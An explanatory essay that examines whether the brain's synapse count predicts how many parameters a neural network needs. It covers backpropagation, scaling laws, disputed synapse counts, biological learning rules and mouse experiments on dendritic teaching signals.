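# Learning Rules, Hardware and Whether Brain Size Predicts the Scale Neural Networks Need

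## What is the argument from a brain's size to a network's size?

The argument from brain size is a way of estimating how large an artificial neural network has to be to do what a brain does. People who use it count a feature of the brain, usually synapses, the connections through which nerve cells signal to one another. They convert the count into parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and take the result as the size the network should have.

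People have reasoned this way since at least the 1980s, and still do. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot calls it the largest "open-weight" system, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a company representative who compared parameters to the neural connections in the human brain and said that more of them raise the upper limit of capability.

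A human brain has more than 100 trillion synapses. If one parameter were equivalent to one synapse, Kimi K3 would be dozens of times too small to match a person, yet networks of about its size already outperform people at many tasks. Either a synapse contributes much less than a parameter, or the comparison leaves something out.

### Neurons and units

In a typical neuron, branching dendrites collect signals from other neurons, the cell body combines them, and a long axon carries the result away. When the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage briefly jumps, which is called a spike. The spike travels to the ends of the axon, where it can release chemicals that cross a thin gap and push the next neuron's voltage up or down. This junction is called a synapse. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of the push in one number,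 the synaptic weight, which changes with the activity of the two neurons and with other factors. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives this account and lists what it omits, such as chemicals that diffuse widely, direct electrical junctions and the possible role of non-neuronal cells.

The artificial neuron goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed treating each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). A unit in a modern network can usually output a range of values instead. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero.

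Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and 2024 Nobel laureate, explained on the talk show StarTalk (2026) how weights can make a unit detect an edge. The unit has large positive weights from three pixels in a column and large negative weights from the three pixels just to their right. If both columns are equally bright, the inputs cancel. If the left column is bright and the right is dim, the total is large, so the unit has detected an edge. Units in the next layer can combine edges into a possible beak, and units after that can combine a beak and an eye into a possible bird's head. The size of a network almost always means its number of parameters, nearly all of which are weights.

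### Training by gradient descent

Nobody can set a billion weights by hand, so a computer adjusts them by gradient descent. The weights start out random. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight, that measure how fast the error changes as that weight changes.

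One could find each slope by changing a single weight slightly and running the network again. Hinton said this would take "like, forever" with a billion weights. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network.

The smallest network that shows how has two weights in sequence. An input *x* feeds a middle unit *h* through weight *w₁*, and *h* feeds the output *y* through weight *w₂*, with no other function in between:

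*h* = *w₁x*  *y* = *w₂h*  *E* = ½(*y* − *t*)²

Here *t* is the right answer and *E* is the error. If *x* = 2, *w₁* = 0.5, *w₂* = 3 and *t* = 5, the forward pass gives *h* = 1 and *y* = 3, so *E* = 2. The next step is to work backwards.

- The slope of the error with respect to the output is *y* − *t* = −2, so a larger output would reduce the error.
- The output depends on *w₂* through *h*, which gives *w₂* a slope of −2 × 1 = −2.
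- The output depends on *h* through *w₂*, which gives *h* a slope of −2 × 3 = −6.
- The middle unit depends on *w₁* through *x*, which gives *w₁* a slope of −6 × 2 = −12.

If each weight moves against its slope by a hundredth of the slope's size, *w₁* becomes 0.62 and *w₂* becomes 3.02, the output rises to about 3.74, and the error drops from 2 to about 0.79. In a large network, the error reaches a unit by many routes. Each route is a chain of multiplications like this one, and the algorithm adds up their results.

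The algorithm multiplied by the second weight to get the −6 it used to correct the first. A computer can look up the second weight, but a synapse has no known way to read the strength of another synapse further along the chain. Researchers call this the weight transport problem, and it is the main reason to doubt that brains learn by textbook backpropagation.

### Scaling laws

When researchers train similar networks of different sizes, the error usually falls along a smooth curve, and a formula fitted to that curve is a scaling law. A common form is

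*L*(*N*) = *L₀* + *aN*^(−α)

where *L* is the error, *N* the number of parameters, *L₀* a floor that no network of this kind gets below, and *a* and α fitted constants. Similar terms cover the amount of training data and computation. Hinton told StarTalk that for several years this made progress predictable enough for developers to judge in advance whether a $100 million enlargement was worth the money. He thought it an open question whether the gains were now petering out.

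The curves tend to be shallow. If α were 0.1, doubling the parameters would remove only about 7% of the error above the floor, and halving that error would take 2¹⁰ (1,024) times as many parameters.

A scaling law describes one kind of network, trained in one way on one kind of data, so a brain is not a point on its curve. If someone could draw a matching curve for brains, with synapses in place of parameters, the synapse-to-parameter ratio would be the number of parameters a network needs to reach a given error, divided by the number of synapses a brain needs to reach the same error. This ratio may differ between tasks, or between a mouse and a human. It is also very sensitive to the error assigned to the brain when the curves are shallow. With a scaling exponent α of 0.1, misjudging the brain's error by 7% changes the ratio by a factor of about two.

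### The argument, and its two conclusions

In its usual form the argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A brain with *S* synapses has some ability.
2. One synapse is worth about one parameter.
3. So a network with about *S* parameters can have that ability, or must be that large to have it.

A related version of the argument concerns speed. It replaces the second premise with the claim that one spike arriving at one synapse is worth about one arithmetic operation, on the grounds that the spike adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Ralph Merkle, Ray Kurzweil and several others estimated the brain's computing power in roughly this way. Their answers differ mostly because they used different synapse counts and firing rates, so, as Carlsmith observes, none of them is a good guide if the basic approach is wrong.

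Let *N\** be the smallest number of parameters with which any network could have the ability. If a network of size *S* *can* have it, the brain sets an upper bound of *S* on *N\**. If a network *must* have at least *S* parameters to have it, the brain sets a lower bound of *S* instead.

Carlsmith compares the argument to building a bridge. If you want to know whether you have enough bricks to bridge a river, and the only bridge you know of contains 100,000, you can be confident that 100,000 is enough. But you have learned almost nothing about whether 60,000 would do, because you studied one bridge and not the limits of bridge-building. If the old bridge is made of steel, you also have to work out how many bricks would replace the steel. The synapse-to-parameter ratio is the equivalent conversion between brains and neural networks.

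The upper bound requires only that a synapse is worth no more than about one parameter. The lower bound requires that a synapse is worth at least that much, and also that no better arrangement could do the same job with fewer connections. Brains evolved under tight energy limits, which gives some reason to expect them to be efficient, but those limits reflected the particular energy needs of cells. Carlsmith reports a dissenting view from Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, who expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. If he is right, the brain's size is close to the minimum for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

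Evidence for one bound does not carry over to the other. If a network with two trillion parameters beats people at some task, then *N\** for that task is at most two trillion, and the brain's 100 trillion connections are not a lower bound. That does not show that 100 trillion parameters would be enough for a task that no network can yet do. If a network with 100 trillion parameters failed at such a task, that would count against the upper bound, at least for that way of training, but it would not prove that the task needs 100 trillion, since a different network might manage with fewer. Hinton's best-known remark on the subject concerns the lower bound. In CBS News' *Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023), he said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections against the brain's 100 trillion and still knew far more than any person, which "suggests it's got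 a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". This is good evidence against a lower bound for *knowing things*, but weaker evidence about the learning method, because a chatbot has also read vastly more than any person could.

Even if some setting of the weights would give a network the ability, training may not find it. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers could match the worm's size and wiring, but they lacked a way to set everything else, including the strengths of the connections. For networks trained by gradient descent, then, a brain's size is an upper bound on the size needed only if gradient descent can find weights about as good as the ones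 brains end up with.

Carlsmith cites work showing that brain size varies as much as twofold among normal people, and he treats their abilities as roughly alike at the precision he needs. An upper bound should come from the smallest brain that has the ability, so using the average brain already sets the bound a little too high.

### How many synapses?

All of this assumes that *S* is known, but published figures for it differ by a factor of ten or more, even before considering how many network parameters a synapse corresponds to.

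The low figures come from multiplying the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron. In 2022 one machine-learning researcher assumed that the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, has 16 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, for a total of 16 trillion. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has some 70 billion neurons but added only about a trillion parameters. Nearly all of its neurons are granule cells, which have around five synapses each. Including the remaining regions, the researcher estimated 10 to 30 trillion "effective parameters" for the whole brain. Hinton's figure is 100 trillion, which he repeated to StarTalk in 2026 when he said that a large language model has about 1% of a person's connections.

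Neither figure is a measurement, but researchers have measured the number of synapses in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average of 164 trillion in five young men, with a standard deviation of about 28 trillion. The researchers sampled the main regions, counted synapses per unit of volume under an electron microscope and multiplied by the volume of each region. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003), by Pakkenberg, Pelvig, Marner and colleagues, gives about 150 trillion.

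The electron-microscope method does not use a neuron count, so it provides an independent check on the multiplication. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, collects three studies that put the average number of cortical neurons at 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Dividing 164 trillion synapses by those numbers gives roughly 16,000, 10,000 and 8,000 synapses per neuron. The BioNumbers database entry *Average number of synaptic connections each neocortical neuron has* gives 7,000.

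The gap between 16 trillion and 100 trillion comes almost entirely from the assumption of 1,000 synapses per neuron. The researcher chose this number, the low end of a textbook range of 1,000 to 10,000, partly because it is easy to work with and partly because many cortical neurons are not pyramidal cells, the large type with the most synapses. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* reports that pyramidal cells have up to about 30,000 synapses each. With 8,000 synapses per neuron instead, 16 billion neurons would have 128 trillion synapses, a little above Hinton's figure. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* notes a lower published total of 60 trillion for the cortex, which is still nearly four times 16 trillion.

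Calling the result "effective" parameters does not justify it. There may well be good reasons to discount synapses, because they are noisy or poorly trained, but that discount belongs in the synapse-to-parameter ratio. Applying it to the synapse count as well would discount them twice.

It is also easy to overestimate the number of synapses in the brain. Multiplying 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each gives 600 trillion, but AI Impacts points out that the 7,000 figure applies to the neocortex and that Wikipedia had applied it to the whole brain, most of whose neurons are in the cerebellum. The upper end of Carlsmith's range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion is probably too high for the same reason, since the range assumes an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. His notes give AI Impacts' own whole-brain estimate as 180 to 320 trillion, which fits the measurements better.

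The figure of 86 billion neurons is itself uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces it to a study of four male brains, whose data only narrow the average to between 73 and 99 billion. A study of five female brains using the same technique gave 61 to 73 billion. The two ranges barely overlap, and nobody has convincingly explained the difference. The uncertainty matters little here because the disputed neurons are mostly cerebellar, judging by the cerebellum's share of the total, and each of those has only a handful of synapses.

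The choice of synapse count can change the conclusion. The same 2022 calculation assigned about 6% of the cortex to language, which it took to be 400 to 700 million neurons, and counted 1,000 parameters per neuron, for a total of 400 to 700 billion. Six per cent of the cortex's 16 billion neurons is nearer one billion, so this estimate was already low. Google's PaLM, a leading language model at the time, had 540 billion parameters, and the researcher concluded that a synapse and a parameter were worth about the same. At 8,000 synapses per neuron, the language areas would have 3 to 6 trillion synapses, PaLM would be six to ten times smaller than those areas, and a synapse would seem to be worth correspondingly less than a parameter. Kimi K3 is likewise four to more than a hundred times smaller than a human brain, depending on whether one counts 10 trillion or 320 trillion synapses.

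### What could make a synapse worth more or less

Better microscopy could settle the count. The ratio is harder to determine because brains and networks differ in several ways, most of which could raise or lower it.

| Difference | Why a synapse might be worth more than a parameter | Why it might be worth less |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | Evolution had a long time to find a rule, and it may beat backpropagation at getting the most from each experience. | A synapse probably works from local signals and gets a cruder correction than the exact slope a weight receives. |
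| Precision and noise | One synapse can hold a fast-changing and a slow-changing strength together, where a weight is one number. | It stores a few bits at best and often fails to transmit. Digital weights commonly have 16 or 32 bits. |
| Spikes and their timing | A neuron may respond to the timing and position of its inputs in ways that take many artificial units to copy. | A spike is all-or-nothing, so a neuron may need several to send the graded value that a unit sends in one step. |
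| Recurrence | Activity loops back through the same synapses, so one synapse can do the work of weights in several layers. | Many networks also reuse weights, applying one edge detector across a whole image. The brain has a separate detector for each position. |
| Continual learning | A network that had to go on learning for decades might need spare parameters that a frozen one does without. | Some synapses may be busy protecting old memories, or waiting for new ones. |
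| Amount of experience | With only a human lifetime of data, a network might need more parameters than it does now. | People have few experiences per connection, so extra synapses may be making up for missing data. |

The entries multiply, and so do their uncertainties. If noise made a synapse worth a quarter of a weight and timing multiplied that by twenty, the ratio would be five parameters per synapse. If each of the six effects could be off by a factor of three either way, errors that all ran in the same direction would make the ratio wrong by a factor of about 700. If the errors were independent, which is doubtful for the learning rule and the amount of experience, the typical error would be around fifteenfold, more than the roughly tenfold difference between 16 trillion and 164 trillion synapses.

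## How do synapses learn, and do brains compute anything like a gradient?

A synapse can change only in response to signals that physically reach it, so the quality of its corrections depends on what those signals contain. Backpropagation gives a standard to compare them with. As Whittington and Bogacz explain in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (2019), the algorithm changes each weight in proportion to the product of two numbers:

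Δ*w* = −η × *a* × *δ*

Here *a* is the activity of the sending unit, and *δ* is the error term of the receiving unit, which is the slope of the error with respect to that unit's output. η sets the size of the step. In the worked example with two weights, the first weight had *a* = 2 and *δ* = −6, so its slope was 2 × −6 = −12.

The sending neuron's activity is available at the synapse through the chemicals it releases there. The error term is harder to get, because it depends on the right answer and on every connection between the receiving neuron and the final output. However, all of a neuron's incoming synapses can share one error term, so a cortex with 16 billion neurons and 164 trillion synapses would need only 16 billion error terms, or about one for every 10,000 synapses.

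Neuroscientists have measured several rules by which synapses change. The rules differ mainly in what takes the place of *δ*.

### Firing together

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when cell A "repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing" cell B, A becomes better at firing B. The popular version is "neurons that fire together wire together", which *Non-Hebbian spike-timing-dependent plasticity in cerebellar circuits* credits to the neurobiologist Carla Shatz. In 1973 Bliss and Lømo found long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in synaptic strength after heavy use, which fitted Hebb's idea.

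The simplest formula for a Hebbian rule is Δ*w* = η × *a* × *b*, where *b* is the receiving neuron's own activity. Backpropagation uses *δ* in place of *b*. In the example network, the input was 2, the middle unit's activity was 1 and the output was 3. With η at 0.01, a Hebbian rule raises the first weight from 0.5 to 0.52 and the second from 3 to 3.03, so the output rises to about 3.15. This reduces the error from 2 to 1.71 if the right answer is 5, but increases it from 2 to 2.31 if the right answer is 1. The rule makes the same changes in both cases because it doesn't include the right answer.

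Hebbian change is still useful for finding regularities in the input, such as features that tend to occur together, but it fails when a neuron has to change to improve a result downstream.

### Timing in milliseconds

For more than twenty years after 1973, experimenters did not separate the effect of the input from the effect of the receiving neuron's spike. Henry Markram and colleagues separated the two in *Regulation of synaptic efficacy by coincidence of postsynaptic APs and EPSPs* (1997). They recorded from two pyramidal cells at once and varied the interval between the input and the receiving cell's spike. The same synapse became stronger or weaker depending on the exact timing.

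This is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. In its common form, an input that arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires becomes stronger, since it may have helped cause the spike, and an input that arrives shortly afterwards becomes weaker. Modellers often write the strengthening half as

Δ*w* = *A* × e^(−Δ*t*/τ)

where Δ*t* is the delay from input to spike, *A* is the largest possible change and τ is roughly 20 milliseconds. An input 10 milliseconds early gets 61% of the largest change, and one 100 milliseconds early gets less than 1%. For an input a full second early, the change is zero for all practical purposes. Yet if a mouse turns left and finds food, the food comes seconds after the spikes that produced the turn.

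Markram and colleagues suggested that the spike reaches the synapse by travelling backwards from the cell body into the dendrites. Neuroscientists call this a back-propagating action potential, which is easy to confuse with the backpropagation algorithm. The spike stays inside a single cell and signals that this cell has fired, whereas an error term would have to come from other cells and carry information about the result. Spike timing therefore gives a synapse better evidence of cause and effect between two neurons, but no evidence of whether the effect was good.

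### Broadcast signals such as dopamine

One way to bring in the result is a chemical that the brain releases widely when things go better or worse than expected. Dopamine is the best-known candidate. In a "three-factor" rule, the activity of the two neurons leaves a temporary mark on the synapse, called an eligibility trace, and the chemical turns the mark into a change:

Δ*w* = η × *M* × *e*

where *e* is what remains of the trace and *M* is the level of the chemical, which every synapse in the region receives alike. Because the trace fades slowly, the chemical can arrive well after the spikes.

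Experimenters have also found chemical gating in the neocortex. *Heterosynaptic plasticity of the visuo-auditory projection requires cholecystokinin released from entorhinal cortex* reports that five pairings were enough to strengthen synapses, even though the input came 200 milliseconds before the receiving neuron fired. The synapses strengthened only when cholecystokinin, a signalling molecule made by some neurons, was present.

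A broadcast signal carries the same information about success to every synapse. In the example network, the error is 2 whether the right answer is 5 or 1, so a signal that carries only the size of the error doesn't show whether the output should rise or fall. The network has to find the direction by trial and error. If its output drifts up by chance and the result improves, the synapses that were active at the time should grow stronger.

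Learning from random weight changes becomes slow as the network grows. Suppose all *N* weights change by small random amounts on each trial. Every weight contributes to the change in the error, so a synapse that compares its own weight change with the change in error gets its own slope plus noise from the other *N* − 1 weights. If the slopes are of similar size, the noise is about √*N* times as large as the slope. Averaging over *n* trials shrinks the noise by a factor of √*n*, so the synapse needs about *N* trials before its own slope stands out. A network with 10,000 weights therefore needs about 10,000 trials to estimate the gradient that backpropagation computes in one backward pass. Randomly changing the neurons' outputs instead of the weights reduces *N* to the number of neurons, but the human cortex has billions of neurons.

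The simulations that Whittington and Bogacz review also suggest that learning from a global chemical signal is slow and does not scale with network size. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist at MIT, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences in 2026 that such learning works but is inefficient, because all the neurons and synapses "basically get only one signal". If brains had no better way to learn, a synapse would probably learn far less from each experience than a weight in an artificial network does.

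### One dendritic event, several seconds of memory

The strongest known exception to the millisecond rules comes from the hippocampus, which is central to memory. Many of its neurons are place cells, each of which fires when the animal is at a particular spot. A plateau potential is a long-lasting rise in voltage in the dendrites, carried by calcium. In 2017 Bittner and colleagues reported that pairing weak inputs with a plateau potential five times could greatly strengthen the synapses involved, even when the inputs arrived seconds before or after it. The effect is now called behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity.

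As the animal runs along a track, each active input seems to leave a trace at its synapse that lasts for seconds. A plateau in one neuron then appears to convert that neuron's traces into lasting changes, so that on later laps it fires at the part of the track where the plateau occurred. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* (Cone and Shouval, 2021) presents a simple mathematical model with separate traces for strengthening and weakening, since the experiments show both.

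The traces reach further along the track when the animal runs faster. If a trace lasted two seconds, a mouse running at 20 centimetres per second would strengthen inputs active up to 40 centimetres before the site of the plateau. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* reports this dependence on speed in learning mice. Within a single lap, previously silent neurons began firing at a place before the spot where the plateau had occurred.

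Experiments give evidence that the event in the neuron causes the lasting change in its responses. Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, used light to activate single hippocampal cells while mice explored a virtual environment. The cells then responded stably at the places where the researchers had activated them.

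Unlike Hebb's rule, this one can change a synapse even when the inputs are too weak to make the neuron fire. *Synaptic memory and CaMKII*, a review of a protein involved in memory, reports that a plateau alone changes nothing. The synapse needs both its own trace and an instruction from elsewhere, which the review attributes to input from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region. A plateau is specific to one neuron, as an error term is, and it can arrive late. It can also store a memory in one trial, whereas gradient descent usually needs many small steps. That may make a synapse more useful than a weight for storing single episodes.

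Plateaus have no known link to an error. An error term is a signed number whose size matches the neuron's effect on the result, whereas a plateau seems to make the neuron respond to whatever was happening around that time. Nobody has shown that plateaus are larger or more frequent in the neurons whose firing would improve the result most.

### Why neuroscientists doubted backpropagation

Crick (1989) raised early doubts in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, calling most of the new networks "unrealistic in important respects". Later writers have described the problems more precisely, and three of them concern how an error term could get to a synapse at all.

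The best known problem is weight transport, which arises because a synapse has no access to the strengths of connections further along the chain. In the example, a second connection from the output back to the middle unit would solve this if it also had a strength of 3. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* states the general requirement that wherever neuron *a* connects to neuron *b*, neuron *b* would need a connection back to *a* of exactly the same strength. Whittington and Bogacz note that two-way connections are more common in the cortex than expected by chance, but many pairs lack them. Even where both connections exist, something would have to keep their strengths equal whenever one changed.

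Another problem is that a computer trains a network in two phases. It runs the input forwards, stops, and then sends errors backwards in a separate calculation that does not change the units' activity. Neurons in a living animal receive new input all the time, and signals returning from later areas change how they fire. *The neural coding framework for learning generative models* adds that units in an early layer cannot adjust until the errors of all the later layers are available.

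The separate phases create a third difficulty, storage. The formula multiplies the error term by the sending unit's activity, and both have to belong to the same example. A computer keeps an exact record of every unit's activity until the error arrives, but a neuron's activity has usually changed by then. The slow traces in the hippocampus suggest that a synapse can keep some record for seconds, but a fading trace mixes everything that happened in that time.

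Theorists have proposed ways around each problem. For an output unit, the change that backpropagation makes can be split into two Hebbian changes:

(*t* − *y*) × *h* = *t* × *h* − *y* × *h*

The network first weakens the connection in proportion to its own answer, *y*, and then strengthens it in proportion to the right answer, *t*. In the example, 5 × 1 − 3 × 1 = 2, which is the correction the second weight needs. If feedback connections also carry the right answer to earlier layers, a similar subtraction approximates backpropagation there. Each synapse uses only the activity of its two neurons, but it also needs a signal for which phase it is in. Whittington and Bogacz describe proposals that brain rhythms provide this signal. They also describe a version in which activity drifts smoothly from the answer towards the target and the synapse responds to the rate of change, though this still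 requires a signal that a target is present.

The weight transport requirement also turned out to be less strict than it looked. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) showed that fixed random feedback connections can carry useful teaching signals through several layers, at least in the networks they tested.

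A different proposal relies on the shape of pyramidal cells. Inputs from earlier areas tend to arrive near the cell body, while feedback from later areas arrives at the far end of the apical dendrite, a long branch that reaches towards the surface of the cortex. If the far end held the teaching signal and the cell body held the ordinary activity, a neuron could handle both at once, without separate phases. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a 2026 model that learns continuously and has an adjustable setting for how strongly the error signal affects the neurons' activity. These models show that something close to backpropagation is possible in tissue, but whether it happens has to be tested in living animals.

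### Looking for a teaching signal in mice

The obstacle to such experiments is that nobody knows what a given neuron should do. If a mouse learns to press a lever, an experimenter can see millions of neurons change but cannot say which of them should have become more active, and so cannot recognise an error term even if one is there.

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, got around this by deciding for themselves how each neuron's activity would affect the task. Nature published the study on 25 February 2026, after this preprint. They picked 8 or 10 pyramidal neurons in each mouse's retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, and randomly split them into two equal groups. A microscope measured the neurons' activity, and a computer turned the difference between the groups into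 the angle of a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in the "towards" group rotated the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the "away" group rotated it back. If the pattern reached the target within 28 seconds, the mouse got a drop of sugar water.

The researchers set the target so that a mouse's ordinary activity would reach it in about half of the trials. Six mice trained for 14 days, averaging 63% accuracy over the first eight days and 80% over the last six. They improved mostly by reducing the activity of the "away" neurons, while the "towards" neurons stayed roughly as active as before.

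To find a teaching signal, the team recorded each neuron in two places, close to the cell body and far up the apical dendrite. Activity in the two places nearly always rose together, so they compared the sizes of the events. They fitted a line that predicted the size of the dendritic event from the size of the event at the cell body, then subtracted the predicted size from the actual size. A positive difference means that the dendrite responded more than expected from the activity at the cell body.

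This made it possible to test whether all the neurons received one broadcast signal or each received its own. A broadcast signal should make the dendrites of both groups respond in the same way when the pattern moved towards the target, while individual signals should make the groups differ. The groups did differ. While the error was falling, the dendritic difference averaged 0.005 standard deviations in the "towards" neurons and −0.14 in the "away" neurons. While the error was rising, the order reversed, at −0.10 and 0.05. All six mice showed this pattern, and it held among neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both conditions, so the dendritic signals did not simply reflect the neurons' firing.

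The groups differed by only about 0.15 standard deviations. Dendritic signals from the whole recorded population also predicted a trial's success or failure two seconds ahead, but with only 57% accuracy, compared with 49% for shuffled data. The fluorescent indicator is slow and noisy, which must explain some of the weakness of both results, so these numbers probably understate how reliable the signals are in the brain.

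The team then tried to remove the signals in a second set of mice by using light to switch on inhibitory neurons in the top layer of the cortex, which suppress the far ends of the dendrites. Both the opposite signals and the learning disappeared. Late in training, these mice reached 56% accuracy, which was not reliably above chance, and earned 1.9 rewards a minute, compared with 3.8 for the others.

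This is the least secure part of the evidence, because the light affected the cell bodies as well as the dendrites. In a separate comparison, it cut the rate of activity at the cell bodies by nearly 80%. The researchers partly allowed for this by resetting the target to suit the lower activity, so the task was no harder to begin with. But neurons that fire so much less may learn badly for other reasons, such as weaker Hebbian learning. The researchers also did not measure synaptic strengths, and they acknowledge that their recordings don't show whether the dendritic signals change synapses or only affect what the neuron does at that moment.

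### Signals after a mistake

A second experiment on mice makes the dendritic signals harder to interpret. Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, studied a part of the frontal cortex that helps to plan movements. They trained mice to lick a left or right spout depending on a sound, then moved both spouts to the right. Mice that aimed for the right spout as before now often hit the left one, and these errors rose from 6% to 42% of the trials in which the sound called for the right spout.

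After 54% of these errors the mouse tried again, licking further to the right, and after the other 46% it gave up or licked the wrong way. Both kinds of trial began with the same movement and the same failure, so a signal that encodes the error should appear in both.

The team imaged the cell bodies and the tuft, the bushy far end of the apical dendrite, on alternate days. On a scale that separated successful trials from corrected errors, tuft activity averaged −0.76 when the mouse corrected itself and −0.12 when it did not. Only the first value differed reliably from zero. The cell-body values were close to zero in both cases, at −0.07 and −0.12.

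The tufts were active when the mouse corrected a mistake, but a mistake alone was not enough to activate them. This does not fit the simple idea that these dendrites receive the error and pass it to the synapses. Scheib and colleagues regard the result as consistent with theories in which tufts help to assign credit, and it may be, since a correction shows which movement would have worked, and that is useful for learning. The activity might equally have helped to produce the second lick, though that would be odd because the cell bodies, which send the neuron's output, did not share it. Scheib and colleagues could not know what each neuron ought to do and did not interfere with the tufts, so their experiment cannot decide between these explanations.

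### From a teaching signal to a gradient

Francioni and colleagues have good evidence that neurons in the cortex can receive signals suited to their own role. Backpropagation needs such signals, which a broadcast chemical cannot supply, but so do several other learning methods. The design of the experiment also leaves three gaps between this result and showing that the brain computes a gradient.

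It did not test the size of the signals. The angle of the pattern depended on the average of each group, so with five neurons in a group, the output had a slope of +0.2 with respect to every "towards" neuron and −0.2 with respect to every "away" neuron. A true error term would be larger for neurons with more influence, but here all the neurons in a group had equal influence.

The experiment also did not test whether errors pass through layers. The computer read the chosen neurons directly, which made them equivalent to a network's output layer. In backpropagation, an output unit's error term does not depend on later weights, because there are none. The weight transport problem first arises one layer further back. A stronger test would look for signals of the right sign in neurons that affect the pattern only through other neurons. Francioni and colleagues say that it remains to be tested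 whether each layer computes its own errors or later layers send them back.

The third gap is how the signals acquired their signs. The mouse could see the pattern, so its cortex could have worked out each neuron's role by trial and error, tracking whether the pattern moved the right way when that neuron was active. This is slow when many neurons affect the result, but here only 8 or 10 did, so there was little interference. The dendritic signals also followed the change in the error, which trial and error would need, whereas textbook backpropagation sends back the error itself. The researchers see a resemblance to another method, target propagation, in which feedback gives each neuron a target activity.

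Which of these is true matters because the quality of the teaching signal determines how much a learner can improve from each experience. As a rough calculation, suppose a learner changes its weights in a direction at an angle θ to the true gradient. If the error surface curves equally in all directions, the best step in that direction reduces the error by cos²θ times as much as the best step along the gradient. That is half as much at 45 degrees and a quarter as much at 60 degrees. For a random direction among *N* weights, the average is 1/*N*, which is why pure trial and error is so slow.

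Error signals with the right sign but no information about size still work well. If the true error terms follow a bell curve centred on zero, using only their signs keeps about 64% of the gain per step. The reliability of the signs matters much more than knowing the size. If each sign is right only 60% of the time, the gain drops to about 2.5%, though repeated experience can average out the mistakes if they are independent. A brain with reliable, neuron-specific signals in every layer could therefore learn nearly as much per step as it would with backpropagation, even without exact gradients. If it had those signals only near its outputs, it would have to train everything else with cruder rules.

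A brain with a slower learning rule needs more experience to reach the same point. The slower rule affects how many synapses the brain needs only if extra synapses can make up for experience that the animal never gets.

The feedback pathway has a more direct effect on the number of synapses a brain needs. A computer uses the same stored weight in the forward and backward passes, but a brain that sent errors back along separate connections, whether matched or random, would need synapses for that purpose alone. If every forward synapse had a partner that carried only errors, half of all synapses would serve only learning, and it would take two synapses to match one parameter. That ratio is close to the most that the feedback pathway could explain, because feedback connections also affect neurons' moment-to-moment activity, and many forward connections have no partner.

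## Do brain-like learning rules still work in large networks?

A learning rule can train a small network well and fail in a large one, because learning depends on identifying which connections changed the error, and a larger network has more connections to check. The human cortex has more than 100 trillion synapses, so a rule that stops working at a few million weights can't explain much of what people learn. Computer scientists can't swap the rule in a living brain, so they do it in artificial networks. They keep the network and the task the same, replace backpropagation with a rule that synapses might plausibly follow, and measure how much worse the network performs.

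### Trial and error slows down with size

Perturbation rules learn by random trial. In weight perturbation, the computer adds a small random amount to every weight at once and measures the error again. If the error has fallen, each weight moves in the direction of its random change, and if it has risen, each moves the opposite way. Node perturbation adds the random amounts to the units instead, and corrects each weight in proportion to the random amount added to the receiving unit and the activity of the sending unit. Both rules use only one number as feedback, the change in error, which a chemical such as dopamine could broadcast.

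Averaged over enough random changes, both rules move the weights the same way as gradient descent, but each single step is much noisier. Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, worked out the cost exactly for a very simple network, in which *M* output units all receive the same *N* inputs and add them up with their own weights. Under any of the rules, one training example multiplies the average error by roughly

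1 − 2η + *K*η²

where η is the step size. The 2η is progress towards the right weights and is the same for every rule. The *K*η² is the damage done by noise, and *K* is about *N* for gradient descent, *MN* for node perturbation and *MN*² for weight perturbation. The best step size is 1/*K*, which removes a fraction 1/*K* of the error per example, so a noisier rule has to take smaller steps. Gradient descent has some noise too, because the gradient from one example is only a rough guide to the gradient over all of them. It therefore slows down as each unit gets more inputs, but not as the network gets more units.

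A network of a million neurons with a thousand synapses each has a billion weights. Its *K* is a thousand for gradient descent, a billion for node perturbation and a trillion for weight perturbation. After *K* examples, the error has dropped to about 37% of its starting value. At one example per second, that takes about 17 minutes with gradient descent, 32 years with node perturbation and 32,000 years with weight perturbation.

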